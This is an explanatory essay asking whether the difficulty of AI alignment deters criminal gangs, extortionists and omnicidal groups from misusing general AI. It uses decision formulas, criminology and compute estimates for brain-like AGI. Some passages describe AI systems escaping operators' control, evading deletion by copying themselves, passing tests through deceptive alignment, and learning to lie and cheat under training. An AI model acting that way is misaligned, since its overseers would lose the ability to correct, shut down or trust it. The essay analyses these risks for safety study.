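# Does the difficulty of AI alignment protect against misuse by small groups?

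## What is the argument that hard-to-align AI deters criminals?

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what the people who build or run it want. People usually discuss it in relation to the large companies that build the most capable systems and might one day lose control of one, but a criminal would have the same problem. Suppose a gang trains a general AI to break into bank accounts, move the money and cover the trail. The gang has to decide whether to switch it on without being sure that it will do as they tell it, or that they could shut it down if it didn't.

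If the chance of losing control of an AI system is enough to stop a criminal gang from switching it on, the difficulty of alignment protects everyone else from the gang. But that chance deters only people with something to lose. A group that wanted humanity to end could switch the system on anyway.

### What the words mean here

General AI (AGI) means an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people, and can plan and act on its own. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) defines it more strictly, as a system that does every kind of intellectual work much better than people. The gang's system does not have to be that capable for the argument to apply, but it does have to work unsupervised, because a program that needs a skilled thief to direct every step will not escape the gang's control.

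Alignment is the degree to which an AI system tries to do what its developer or operator wants, whether that is good or bad. A system that robs banks because its owners want it to is well aligned with them, though many people take "aligned" to mean "well behaved". It would not be well aligned with them if it refused out of concern for the depositors. *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues more generally that any method that could reliably point an AGI at the flourishing of all sapient life could also point it at anything else.

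So a criminal needs alignment as much as a company does. Companies train their chatbots to be helpful, honest and harmless. A gang training its own system would leave out harmlessness, which makes a model refuse criminal requests, but it could hardly leave out the other two. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung remark, a system with too little training in helpfulness or honesty is arguably much less dangerous, and a criminal has no use for one that ignores instructions or lies about what it has done. The training methods work regardless of who applies them. In the best known, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people, who could be anyone, compare a model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the ones they preferred. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", which describes a variant where a language model supplies the feedback, concedes that such methods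 make it "easier to train pernicious systems".

Partial alignment is good enough for some tasks or for some time, but not reliable across all tasks and times. Escape happens when an AI system acts on its own aims and its operator can no longer correct it or shut it down. Misuse is harm that the operator intended. A small actor is an individual, gang, sect or cell without the resources of a state or large company.

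### The argument

With those terms the gang's reasoning goes like this:

1. To misuse a general AI, a group has to control it.
2. To control it, the group has to align it.
3. General AI is hard to align.
4. A small group is unlikely to manage it.
5. A system that escaped would hurt the group along with everyone else.
6. So a group that wants profit or power, and hopes to live to enjoy them, should hold back.

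The part of the argument with a published defence is the claim that misuse requires control of the AI, and control requires alignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reason that the operators of an unaligned AGI cannot get it to act reliably on their goals, so their plans for it fail. Without any prior alignment, they write, catastrophic misuse "seems extremely hard, perhaps in many cases practically impossible". They were asking whether progress on alignment trades one kind of catastrophe for another, building on Friederich (2023), who warned that a completely aligned AGI would by definition try to do whatever its operators want, and would give them enormous power. Friederich's warning is that alignment is enough to make misuse possible. The deterrence argument depends instead on misuse being impossible without alignment, which is the claim Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung spell out.

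The argument may apply less to theft than to catastrophe. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung have in mind cases on the scale of one group subjugating the rest of humanity, which takes a long plan and steady obedience, whereas emptying some bank accounts might take an afternoon. They also allow that partial alignment may be enough for a single act of misuse, and that with a very powerful system a single act could already be catastrophic. But partial alignment would not give a gang of thieves a system that changes its goals when they change theirs. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish static alignment, where a system's goals match the operator's present goals, from dynamic alignment, where the match survives a change of mind. If the gang wants every account at a bank emptied on Monday but wants to stop on Wednesday because the police are getting close, a system with only static alignment will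 keep stealing.

There are two other ways around the need for alignment. One is to control a system that doesn't share your aims. The gang could keep its system on a single machine and have a member approve every transfer, though it is hard to be confident that people can control a system at least as clever as they are. The other is to need very little from the system. In *ASI existential risk*, a talk on artificial superintelligence, Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger is the power such a system would confer and the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, much more than the system going rogue. If he is right, a group might get what it wanted from a few good answers, and the system's loyalty after that would not matter.

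The claim that alignment is hard is much more common, and some people put it very strongly. *Position Paper* (2025), an essay on what to expect from AGI agents, argues that complete alignment or near-total control of them is impossible in principle. It argues that the best we can hope for is "bounded alignment", meaning behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone the agent affects, which is about what we expect of well-behaved people and trained animals. This is less discouraging to a gang than it sounds, because gang leaders already work through people they only partly control. But the gang cannot use bounded alignment as the essay defines it, because the people it robs will not find the system's behaviour acceptable. The gang wants a system that obeys a few people at the expense of everyone else, and whether that is easier or harder to train than bounded alignment is an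 open question.

Step 4 (that a small group would fail) doesn't follow from the difficulty of alignment alone. It follows if alignment takes staff, money or time that the group doesn't have. But if someone else published a solution, the group could copy it.

The usual reason to expect an escaped system to hurt the gang is what AI theorists call instrumental convergence. Power and resources are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system with almost any goal has a reason to gather them and to stop people from interfering, including the gang that trained it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find this reasoning credible but not established. They discuss the reply that seizing extreme power has drawbacks, so a system might seek less, and they grant that a misaligned system with a limited goal, such as "have fun tonight", might pose a comparatively low risk of takeover. If the system escaped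 but left the gang alone, the gang would lose its investment and perhaps not much else. How strongly the risk of escape deters the gang therefore depends on what it expects an escaped system to do.

The conclusion also covers only what the gang *should* do, not what it will do. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a Slate Star Codex essay that Scott Alexander wrote just after the founding of OpenAI, illustrates the difference with a parable. Some well-meaning people in the 1920s worry that one country will monopolise atomic weapons, so they discover a bomb that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T engine and post the instructions to every household. Unless the builder gets it exactly right, the bomb usually goes off during construction and destroys the hemisphere. Within a week both hemispheres are gone. Step 5 applied to every builder in the story, and enough of them went ahead anyway. When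 Alexander turns to AI, he blames carelessness, arguing that if everyone has the plans, the most careless person in the world sets the pace. The parable shows that the argument assumes a criminal will see the danger and believe in it, though it proves nothing about real gangs.

The same essay has the earliest clear, easily cited statement of the first two steps. A journalist had asked OpenAI's founders whether giving AI to everyone would empower "Dr. Evil." Sam Altman answered that many AIs in many hands would stop the occasional bad actor. Alexander replied that all such talk assumes you *can* use a superhuman AI, and that if Dr. Evil managed it we should be delighted, because anyone having usable control over the first superintelligence would be more than we have any right to expect.

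Alexander still does not make the deterrence argument, because he does not go on to say that Dr. Evil, knowing this, would leave his machine switched off. Other parts of the argument appear online. *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, another forum post, holds that the main risk is people deliberately using AGI for evil. A reader objected in a reply to the post that someone has to solve the control problem before it matters who gives the commands. Nobody seems to have combined these parts into a claim about small groups, so it is fairest not to attribute the argument to anyone.

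### The objection

The possibility that an AI will escape control frightens a thief because the thief plans to live afterwards, but it gives no such reason to hold back to someone who wants everyone dead, including themselves.

*Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) laid the groundwork for this objection by imagining a world in which every citizen has access to a doomsday button and asking who would press it. Torres argued that to want extinction, a person must place little value on surviving the catastrophe and must also want everyone else to die. That rules out most of the people we usually worry about. States and political terrorists want to change the world and go on living in it, and even a suicide bomber typically dies so that a group will survive. This leaves a small class of omnicidal actors, people or groups who want all, or nearly all, of humanity to die. Torres was not writing about the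 difficulty of alignment, but a general AI likely to escape and kill everyone would be close to a doomsday button, and omnicidal actors are the people it would fail to deter.

The objection does more damage than it first appears to. It removes the fear of escape, and it also undercuts the claim that misuse needs control. Misuse is harm that the operator intended. If a sect switches on a system in the hope that it will escape and kill everyone, and it does, then the sect has misused it successfully without controlling it at all. Hard alignment, which stood between the thief and the money, is no obstacle to the sect. (An escaped system might have no interest in killing everyone, so the sect is gambling too.)

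This objection has no clear author either. The post about deliberate evil lists things people will try, including users of the message board 4chan launching a rogue AI for fun, which is at least an example of people who are attracted by the loss of control. *The Shattered Leviathan*, an essay in a personal newsletter, criticizes a proposal for governing AGI because it relies on rational actors and overlooks apocalyptic cults and nihilists who would rather destroy than rule. The essay is about political institutions, though, so it is weak support for the objection.

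### Accident or misuse?

People who write about AI risk often sort disasters into accidents, which the operators did not intend, and misuse, which they did. The two groups in this argument complicate that division. If a system escaped and killed everyone, that would be an accident if thieves had switched it on but what the operators intended if an omnicidal sect had, even though the system may have behaved in exactly the same way.

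A commenter on *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, a LessWrong post from early 2023, proposed a rule for mixed cases. If someone tries to become dictator but fails to align the AI, the result counts as an accident, because what they wanted from the AI doesn't matter if they are completely unable to get it. This rule fits the thief but not the sect, which gets what it wanted despite having no more control than the would-be dictator. For deterrence, it is better to ask separately whether the operators kept control and whether they welcomed the result.

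The post criticizes the division between accident and misuse for a different reason. It argues that "accident" excuses people who should have known better, that "misuse" suggests a supervillain, and that most of the danger lies between the two, in negligence and competitive pressure. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, the post argues, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to humanity for a large personal benefit. That description fits the gang. Thieves who understood the odds and switched the system on anyway did not have an unforeseeable accident, and their willingness to take such odds is what would defeat the deterrent. Several readers objected to the complaint about the word "accident", pointing out that people assign plenty of blame for accidents such as Three Mile Island. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung agree with the post's larger point, noting that the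 usual categories leave out structural risks, such as militaries adopting autonomous weapons because each fears that its opponents will.

Torres's division between error and terror is also based on intention, and Torres thought that far more people could cause a catastrophe by error than would ever cause one on purpose. In a later paper, Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres proposes combining this approach with the researcher Luke Kemp's question of who would be most responsible if a global catastrophe had happened. That question has an answer in the gang's case, even though the gang never meant to kill anyone.

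Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, replace the two categories with five, based on who, if anyone, intended to kill: states, institutions, individuals, the AI itself, or no one. This puts the two groups in different categories. The sect's catastrophe counts as intentional killing by individuals. The thieves' catastrophe counts as intentional killing by the AI if the escaped system set out to kill people, and as unintentional if they died as a side effect of something else it was doing. But the scheme is based on intent to kill, not on a wish for extinction, and Critch and Tsimerman borrow a rule from homicide law under which an intent to kill some people carries over to everyone who dies as a result. A gang that switched on its system to murder one rival and then lost control of it would seem to land in the same category as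 the sect, even though fear of escape could have stopped the gang but not the sect.

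## When would the risk of losing control deter someone?

When a gang can't be sure of controlling its AI system, its decision to use the system depends on how much it stands to gain, how likely it is to lose control, and how badly losing control would hurt it. A short formula separates these three factors.

Let p be the gang's own estimate of the chance that the system stays under control. G is what the gang gains if it does, L is what the gang loses if the system escapes, and c is the cost of trying, which the gang pays either way. A gang that weighs these coolly goes ahead only if

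pG − (1 − p)L > c

which is the same as

p > (L + c) / (G + L).

This is only an illustration. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real gang, and all the numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose trying takes no money or effort (c = 0) and success would be worth 10. If an escape would kill the gang, and its members put that loss at 100, the chance of keeping control, p, must exceed 100/110, or about 0.91, for trying to be worthwhile. If an escape would mostly hurt strangers, the gang's own loss might be only 5, for the trouble of going into hiding, and p need only exceed 5/15, or about 0.33. A gang that thought it had an even chance of keeping control would leave the system off in the first case and switch it on in the second.

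L counts only the losses the gang cares about, which can include harm to others, such as its members' children. Suppose an escape would cause a loss of 5 to the gang and 10,000 to everyone else. A gang that cared about strangers as much as itself would go ahead only if p were above 0.999, but a selfish one would go ahead at 0.34. For someone who wanted everyone dead, L could be zero or even negative. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of research on advanced AI by an international group of experts, lists a desire to cause harm among the possible motives for giving up control on purpose, but notes limited evidence about how many people would do so.

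The formula also leaves out the most common kind of software failure, in which the software doesn't work but does no harm. Suppose the gang sees a 60% chance of control, a 35% chance that the system is useless but harmless, and a 5% chance that it escapes and kills them. The expected result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 1, so the gang goes ahead, even though 0.6 is far below the threshold of 0.91. The high threshold holds only if failing to control the system usually means it escapes.

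### Two kinds of deterrence

You can deter someone from attacking by threatening to hurt them for it, or by making the attack likely to fail. Strategists call these deterrence by punishment and deterrence by denial, and usually trace the distinction to the political scientist Glenn Snyder's *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). Swan's *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity* illustrates denial with a parked car. If the owner fits a camera or leaves nothing valuable inside, thieves are more likely to pick an easier target. In Schaub's (2009) account of both kinds, the adversary compares the expected value of defiance with that of compliance. Denial reduces what it can expect to gain from defiance, and punishment increases what it can expect to lose.

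Deterrence by consequences means holding back from an act because its likely results would hurt the person who acts. That name fits better here than "deterrence by punishment" because nobody imposes an escaped AI on the gang as a penalty. In the formula, this kind of deterrence works through L. Deterrence by denial means holding back because the act would probably fail. It works through p, since a low chance of control reduces the expected gain, pG.

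Hard alignment does both, because a lower p makes the gain less likely and the harm more likely. If L is zero, only denial remains, and the rule becomes p > c/G. With a gain of 10 and a cost of 2, the gang needs only slightly more than a one in five chance of success. If the cost is zero, any chance above zero is enough. Denial alone therefore deters people only when the cost of trying is high relative to the gain. For example, a burglar who faces no consequences can try every door handle in the street, because each try takes little effort.

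People often learn that something won't work by trying it and failing. *Beyond deterrence* (2023), an article on military strategy, argues that denial works through emotions such as despondency, resignation and disappointment. Failing to open a dozen good locks will discourage a burglar and do little harm. But a group that has to run its AI system to find out whether it obeys may not get that many attempts, because an early failure could mean losing control of the system.

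### What has to be true

For hard alignment to protect other people from a particular group, four things have to hold:

1. Control is in fact hard for that group.
2. The group knows it.
3. The group expects an escape to hurt its own members.
4. No more reliable tool offers the same gain.

How hard AI systems are to control is partly an open scientific question. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it remains unclear whether existing research on misalignment will be enough as systems become more capable, and early evidence suggests that more capable systems are more likely to exploit the feedback people train them with. This gives the argument some support, but the evidence comes from people trying to build well-behaved systems, and a gang may accept a system that behaves less well.

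The condition about other tools affects whether a gang uses AI more than whether people are harmed. If the gang can get the same money with ordinary phishing emails, it has even less reason to switch on a dangerous AI, but people still lose their money. The formula assigns a value of zero to leaving the system off, while Schaub's comparison allows any value. If the gang could make 6 by ordinary crime, p would have to exceed 0.96 for the AI to be worth using when escape is deadly, and 0.73 when escape mostly hurts strangers.

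The same adjustment can weaken the deterrent. A gang that expects its rivals to wipe it out next month might value doing nothing at −50, and it should then accept a deadly system at any p above 0.45. In 1941, Japan's government knew war was dangerous but went to war because it thought the alternatives were worse.

### How offenders judge risk

In the formula, doubling the probability of an escape has almost the same effect as doubling its severity. A gang that puts p at 0.95 and would die in an escape has an expected result of 9.5 − 5 = 4.5, so it goes ahead. It would be deterred if the loss doubled to 200, which lowers the result to −0.5, or if the chance of escape doubled to 10%, which lowers it to −1.

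Real offenders do not behave like this. Nagin's *Deterrence*, a review of the criminological evidence, concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment. He relies on five studies he finds convincing. Deterrence worked most clearly in a randomized trial by Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski of ways to collect overdue court fines, where the imminent threat of even a short time in jail was a powerful incentive to pay. Helland and Tabarrok studied California's "three strikes" law, which imposed 25 years or more in prison for a third serious conviction. They found that people with two strikes had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people who had been tried for a second strike but convicted of a lesser offense.

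The other three studies found no deterrent effect. Raphael and Ludwig looked at much longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia. Lee and McCrary looked for a drop in offending when people in Florida turned 18 and moved into the harsher adult courts. Hjalmarsson also studied young men reaching the age of criminal majority, but used survey answers, so she could check whether they had noticed the change. On average, they thought their chance of jail for stealing a car had risen by 5.2 percentage points, but she found no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

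Nagin infers that some punishment deters crime, but that lengthening an already long sentence deters very little more. This is a problem for the argument about AI, because the threat of an escape that kills everyone would deter almost entirely through its severity. If a gang reacted to a loss of 100 as though it were 20, the threshold would fall from 0.91 to 0.67. However, the studies compare shorter and longer prison terms, and no trial could test the threat of extinction. Death may be different enough to deter people whom an extra ten years in prison would not.

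Certainty is harder to supply. Nagin points out that the certainty of punishment is a chain of probabilities (arrest, then conviction given arrest, and so on) and that equal changes at different links need not deter equally. The gang faces a similar chain, since the system has to be misaligned, escape, and then hurt the gang. If the gang gave each step a 50% chance, given the steps before it, it would put its chance of being hurt at one in eight. Offenders can also learn about arrest from friends who have been through it, but the gang couldn't learn about an AI takeover this way. According to a National Institute of Justice bulletin based on earlier work by Nagin, even draconian punishment is an ineffective deterrent if criminals think they have only a slim chance of being caught.

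The gang may be overconfident, because p in the formula is its own estimate and may be far from the true chance of control. A gang whose real chance of control was 0.5 but who believed it was 0.95 would switch on even a system that could kill them all. Testing the system might make them more confident without making them safer, because a system with deceptive alignment, a kind of misalignment that is hard to detect at first, would pass their tests. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* describes a concern about deceptive alignment and cites some evidence that standard safety techniques cannot easily detect or fix certain cases once they emerge.

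Impatience has a similar effect. The money arrives this week, but the escape, if it comes, may be a year away. A gang that gives a loss next year a tenth of its weight treats a loss of 100 as 10, which lowers the threshold from 0.91 to 0.5. It is less clear how far offenders think like this. Surveys of deterrence research often rank the speed of punishment between certainty and severity, but Nagin notes that researchers have studied it far less, partly because it is difficult to measure. He adds that even in theory quicker punishment does not have to deter more, since a person facing prison may prefer to get it over with.

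### Accomplices nobody trusts

Criminals already work with partners who may cheat them. If untrustworthy partners deterred people from crime, that would be good evidence that an untrustworthy AI would deter them too.

The risk of losing control of an AI might deter people in much the same way that distrust deters criminals from working together. *Trust, Salience and Deterrence*, a paper on the economics of organized crime, points out that the law can stop a lone offender only by making the expected penalty large enough, but can also stop a group by destroying the trust between its members. But Greene (2024), in *Trusting the Untrustworthy*, argues that although scammers and the police ought to make cooperation rare in illicit markets, the potential payoffs are high enough that people find ways to cooperate anyway. The payoff from a general AI could also be very high, so some people might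 use one even if they didn't trust it.

Terrorist leaders are a closer parallel, since they have to send out people they can barely supervise. *Bureaucracy and Control in Terrorist Organizations* (Shapiro, 2008) gives several reasons why the people who carry out attacks want different things from their leaders. Recruits who are good at violence tend to like it more than is useful, and people in hiding lose touch with the politics. Leaders of al-Qaeda in Iraq wrote to one cell telling it to kill fewer people, because otherwise "people will start fighting us in the streets". A former bomb-maker for the Ulster Volunteer Force, a loyalist paramilitary group in Northern Ireland, told Shapiro that his leader, unlike an admiral in a regular navy, had to worry about being shot by his own men.

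These leaders mostly went ahead, but the risk that their own men would ruin the cause or kill them made them try to supervise more closely. Jemaah Islamiyah, an Islamist group in Indonesia, had some members file their travel expenses. Supervision also creates a security risk, because the police may find any message or form. Shapiro later wrote a book about this trade-off, *The Terrorist's Dilemma*.

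His 2008 paper models the problem. The leader knows the best target, which the model treats as a point on a line, but the operative would rather strike a distance d away from it. Telling the operative anything also makes the government more likely to stop the attack. If the leader names the target truthfully, the operative aims d to one side. The leader therefore has a reason to name a point d to the other side, which gives the operative a reason to disbelieve the leader. However small d is, fully honest orders don't work in a single round. The leader can only indicate a rough range, which gets rougher as the disagreement grows.

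In a two-round version, punishment can restore honest orders, but only if it hurts the operative enough to be worth avoiding and hurts the leader little enough that the operative believes the leader will carry it out. A gang could threaten to delete a disobedient AI, and a system with its own goals might have a reason to avoid deletion. But the threat is hard to believe if the gang has spent everything it had on the system, as it may have, and once the system has copied itself elsewhere, deleting the gang's copy would not destroy it.

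In Shapiro's model, leaders know more than their operatives, which is another advantage the gang would lack. Shapiro notes that most models of delegation assume the agent knows more than the boss. A gang using a general AI would be in that usual position or a worse one, because the AI would understand the job better than they do. However, they could monitor an AI on their own premises without making phone calls that the police can tap.

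Criminals' strongest tools for binding each other depend on having something to hold over a person. Gambetta and Przepiorka's *Sharing Compromising Information as a Cooperative Strategy* describes how rule-breakers can make themselves trustworthy by handing over evidence of what they have done. Paolo Campana and Federico Varese tested a version of this using police wiretaps of about 1,400 contacts among 51 members of a Neapolitan Camorra group and 295 contacts among 22 members of a Russian mafia group in Rome. Campana reports in *A matter of mistrust*, an article for Canada's national police, that members who shared knowledge of violent acts cooperated more, even on jobs such as money laundering that needed no violence. That knowledge bound people more tightly than kinship did. Relatives could also serve as hostages. In the Sicilian Mafia war of the early 1980s, killers murdered eight relatives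 of the Mafioso Tommaso Buscetta.

A general AI has no family to threaten and can't go to prison, so criminals' long experience with bad partners is less reassuring than it seems. A criminal who understood this would set p lower for an AI than for a human accomplice. But that experience may have taught criminals that bad partners are manageable.

### The thief

The deterrent should work best on a thief, who would gain only money, wants to live to spend it, and has other ways to steal. If a thief believed the system was likely to kill everyone, the threshold of 0.91 would be about right.

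The risk of losing control may not deter a thief who expects to suffer little from it. Someone who sets a program to emptying bank accounts will probably think of prison, or of the program stealing from them too, long before thinking of the end of the world. This is the case where L is 5. The theft may also be over before anything goes wrong. If the thief collects the 10 whether or not the system escapes later, the condition becomes G − (1 − p)L > c. If attempts are free and escape is deadly, p still has to exceed 0.9. But if the thief loses only 5 from an escape, the thief still gains overall even when escape is certain.

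The thief is also the most likely to have a more reliable tool available. A less capable program that the thief directs at every step may be enough to rob a bank's customers, and it is much less likely to escape. A thief who gives up on general AI will probably go on stealing, like Swan's car thief, who moves on to an easier car.

### The extortionist

An extortionist may be able to make a victim pay just by threatening to switch the system on. This is a threat even if nobody could control the system afterwards. The lack of control may make it more credible, because victims may believe that criminals would risk everyone's lives, including their own, even if they doubt that criminals would kill everyone deliberately.

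Suppose the victim pays with probability q, and the extortionist switches the system on if the victim refuses. Let r be the chance that it then escapes and kills everyone. The extortionist's expected result is qG − (1 − q)rL, where G is the gain from being paid and L is the loss from the catastrophe. With G = 10 and L = 100, the threat is worthwhile only if q is above 0.91 when catastrophe is certain (r = 1), but q has to exceed only 0.33 when the chance of catastrophe is one in twenty. A government might pay to avoid a one in twenty chance of disaster. The extortionist therefore needs a system, aligned or not, that is dangerous enough to scare the victim but not so dangerous that carrying out the threat is suicide.

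Extortion still requires some control over the AI. In the first chapter of a book that NATO (2021) summarizes, Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation stresses that deterrence takes assurances as well as threats. Extortion does too, because the victim has to believe that paying will prevent the harm. An extortionist who hasn't switched the system on can give that assurance by leaving it off, but one who has already started it and promises to stop it on payment needs a system that obeys a shutdown order. Proving that the threat is real raises a similar difficulty, since the obvious way to show that you have a dangerous AI is to run it. Someone who is bluffing avoids both problems because they don't need an AI.

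### The seeker of power

Someone who wants to rule a country, or the world, needs much more from the system. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung mention seizing control covertly and manipulating whole populations into accepting new leaders, neither of which could be done quickly. Suppose the system has a 0.95 probability of staying under control each month, independently of the other months. The probability that it stays under control throughout a two-year plan is then 0.95²⁴, or about 0.29. If the monthly probability is 0.98, the two-year probability is about 0.62.

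But the gain is bigger too. Someone who valued ruling the world as much as staying alive would have G = 100 and L = 100, and should try whenever p is above 0.5. The two-year plan would then be worth attempting if the monthly chance of keeping control were 0.98, but not if it were 0.95. Small differences in how well the system can be controlled, or small errors in estimating this, can therefore change whether the attempt is worthwhile for this person.

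For that reason, progress on alignment helps the seeker of power more than the thief. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that the methods that stop a chatbot from spreading dangerous instructions could also turn it into a tool for censorship and manipulation. A would-be ruler who could copy such methods would have a higher p without doing any alignment research.

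Controlling the system would also bring back the problem of accomplices. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that when people share an AGI, each of them might turn it against everyone else, which would include the partners who helped build it. If a leader's followers could all give orders to an obedient system, the leader would have as much to fear from them as from a disobedient system.

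## How would a small group get a general AI, and how hard would it be to control?

A small group could get a general AI by training one from scratch or by taking one that someone else has trained. A system the group trains itself has only the alignment the group manages to give it. The makers of an existing system have already worked on getting it to follow instructions, so it may already do mostly what the group tells it. Fear of losing control should therefore deter a group that trains its own system much more than one that takes someone else's.

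The cost of training currently prevents small groups from building a leading AI system. The leading systems are large language models, which learn to predict text from a vast amount of human writing and power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-4, mostly in 2022, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI cited in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. A top gaming graphics card of that time, running at full speed, would have needed more than 7,000 years to perform that many operations. The largest models since then have taken even more computing.

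*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) repeats a projection by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that the cost of training a model to any given level of ability falls about a thousandfold in five years. On that trend, matching the best model of 2024 would cost about as much as a family car in 2029. Kembery warns that progress may hit a ceiling before then. Even if the trend holds, it helps a gang less than it seems to, because a gang that waited for general AI to become that cheap would be years behind the first company to build one, and by then it could probably get one without training anything.

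So a gang would have good reason to train its own general AI only if someone found a far cheaper way to do it, which Byrnes expects to happen.

### Byrnes's estimate

Byrnes doubts that language models will ever become general AI. He expects it to come from a different kind of system, which he calls brain-like AGI because it would use the same algorithmic tricks as the human brain. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he estimates how much computing such a system would need once people had spent a few years making it efficient. The system has to be as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. Since von Neumann reached that level with a human brain, the computing that a brain does should be an upper limit on what is required.

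The estimate adjusts figures from a report by the researcher Joe Carlsmith, and it goes like this:

1. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons. Carlsmith allowed up to 10¹⁵.
2. Each synapse carries between 0.1 and 1 signals a second, and Byrnes thinks 0.1 is the better guess. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals a second in the whole brain.
3. Carlsmith allowed between 1 and 100 arithmetic operations to reproduce the effect of each signal. Byrnes takes 1, partly because one plausible account of what these neurons do reduces it to simple logic.
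4. The brain therefore does at most about 10¹⁴ operations a second.
5. An Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming card on sale in January 2023, does about 8.3 × 10¹³.

Carlsmith's highest figures would give 10¹⁷ operations a second, a thousand times as many. Byrnes still regards 10¹⁴ as very conservative, because a programmer who understood what the brain computes would not need to simulate its neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers enormously faster by just multiplying them than by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator doing so. For this reason he would divide the estimate by perhaps another 100, though he admits that he gives no justification for that number.

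The card also needs enough memory. Byrnes guesses that GPT-3, an earlier language model, would fit into 100 gigabytes and holds 100 times as much general knowledge as any person. A person's general knowledge would then fit into 1 gigabyte. If such knowledge takes up a tenth of the cortex, the whole cortex stores about 10 gigabytes, and the card could read all of it 100 times a second. In 2024 he decided that the 10-gigabyte estimate was too low, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. He now prefers a limit of 100 gigabytes. That is more than the card's own memory can hold, but he kept his conclusions because he had already allowed for errors of about that size.

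Those conclusions are that a single high-end gaming PC from January 2023 could run a human-level AGI at human speed (75% credence), and that one from 2033 could run it at no less than a fifth of human speed (85% credence).

A small group would also have to train the system. Training a language model takes vastly more computing than running it. The difference is much smaller for people, since an engineer takes about 20 years to raise, and so about 20 times the computing that the engineer's brain does in a year of work. Byrnes points out that if a brain-like system had the same ratio, people could train it from scratch on the kind of hardware that runs it.

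Taken literally, 20 years at 10¹⁴ operations a second is about 6 × 10²² operations, some 300 times fewer than training GPT-4 took, but the gaming card would need 24 years to do them. *Foom & Doom 1* estimates that training on a single card would take perhaps many months, assuming an AI could learn at least 100 times as fast as a person. Some of that speed would come from learning in parallel, which doesn't help much on a single card that is already fully occupied. The rest has to come from needing less experience than a child does, or fewer than 10¹⁴ operations a second. In practice, Byrnes expects people to use something like ten H100s, Nvidia's much faster data-centre chips. He thinks that once the method is known, tens of thousands of actors around the world will be able to train a superintelligence.

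### Is it really that cheap?

When Byrnes made his estimate, 108 people on the forecasting site Metaculus had predicted how much computing a human-level AGI would need five years after its first demonstration. Their median was 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, which would take about 3,600 of his gaming cards to run one system. Byrnes calls this too high by a factor of at least 3,000, and suspects the forecasters assumed that algorithms would not improve much. He also notes that Metaculus's standard for human-level AGI was far below von Neumann's ability, so a huge and inefficient language model might meet it.

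Commenters on his post raised more specific problems. One pointed out that a graphics card reaches its top speed only on dense grids of numbers, while the connections in a brain are sparse. If the gaps are filled with zeros, the card has to handle 10¹⁵ connections, and updating them 100 times a second takes 10¹⁷ operations a second. The same commenter calculated that reading the data from memory fast enough would take 100 of the gaming cards. Another, who counted one byte per synapse, estimated 68 terabytes, which would fill about 850 data-centre cards with 80 gigabytes each. Jacob Cannell, who also writes about the computing needs of brain-like AI, thought that training would take around 1,000 cards, again because of memory.

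Byrnes replied that synapses are a poor measure of memory, since one fact may need many synapses if the brain uses it in many different calculations. Still, he lowered his probabilities slightly after hearing from Cannell. His biggest remaining worry is that researchers will resort to brute force because they have missed some principle that makes the brain efficient.

The difference between one card and a thousand matters less for the deterrence argument than it might seem. Byrnes reports that eight data-centre chips cost less than $10 an hour to rent in 2023. At that price, a thousand would cost up to about $900,000 a month, which is too much for a cell of five people but not for a rich criminal gang. For now, no group can build a general AI because nobody knows how. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about how the cortex works. Byrnes guesses that discovering how to build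 a general AI will take between 5 and 25 years.

Another objection is that a small group would not get brain-like AGI early, even if it may eventually be cheap. A long reply to *Foom & Doom 1* argues that the first versions will be inefficient and need large clusters of chips. It predicts that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone with a much bigger cluster will have trained a system that can automate large parts of AI research. Byrnes answers part of this in his earlier post. He says people do far more experiments on small clusters than on huge ones, so a start-up or a university group could well make the discovery. He also expects the step from an unimpressive prototype to superintelligence to take at most two years and about 30 person-years of work.

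A danger can deter a gang only if the gang knows about it. If the reply is right, the gang will be copying something that large companies have already built, and it will have seen what happened to them. But if Byrnes is right, the technology will look like an obscure branch of research until shortly before it becomes dangerous, so the gang may have nobody to learn from.

### Why a brain-like system would be hard to align

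The cheap system that Byrnes expects would also be hard to control. *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) traces this to where an AI gets its abilities. A language model gets most of them by imitating people. In pretraining, its main training stage, it learns which words people tend to write next, and then it writes those words itself. Later training mostly makes some of the habits it picked up more common than others. Byrnes illustrates this with invented numbers for a model's chance of getting a difficult mathematical proof right. It might be 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on people's preferences, and 30% after practice on problems with answers that a computer can check. Measured in powers of ten, about 95% of that improvement comes from imitation.

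A model that imitates human writing picks up people's behavior as well as their skills. Helpful people in that writing usually aren't planning to betray the person they are helping, so the model will mostly be helpful without such a plan too. Byrnes therefore agreed with most researchers that the language models of 2025 were generally not scheming against their users, though he thought that heavier training on getting results was making them more likely to lie and cheat.

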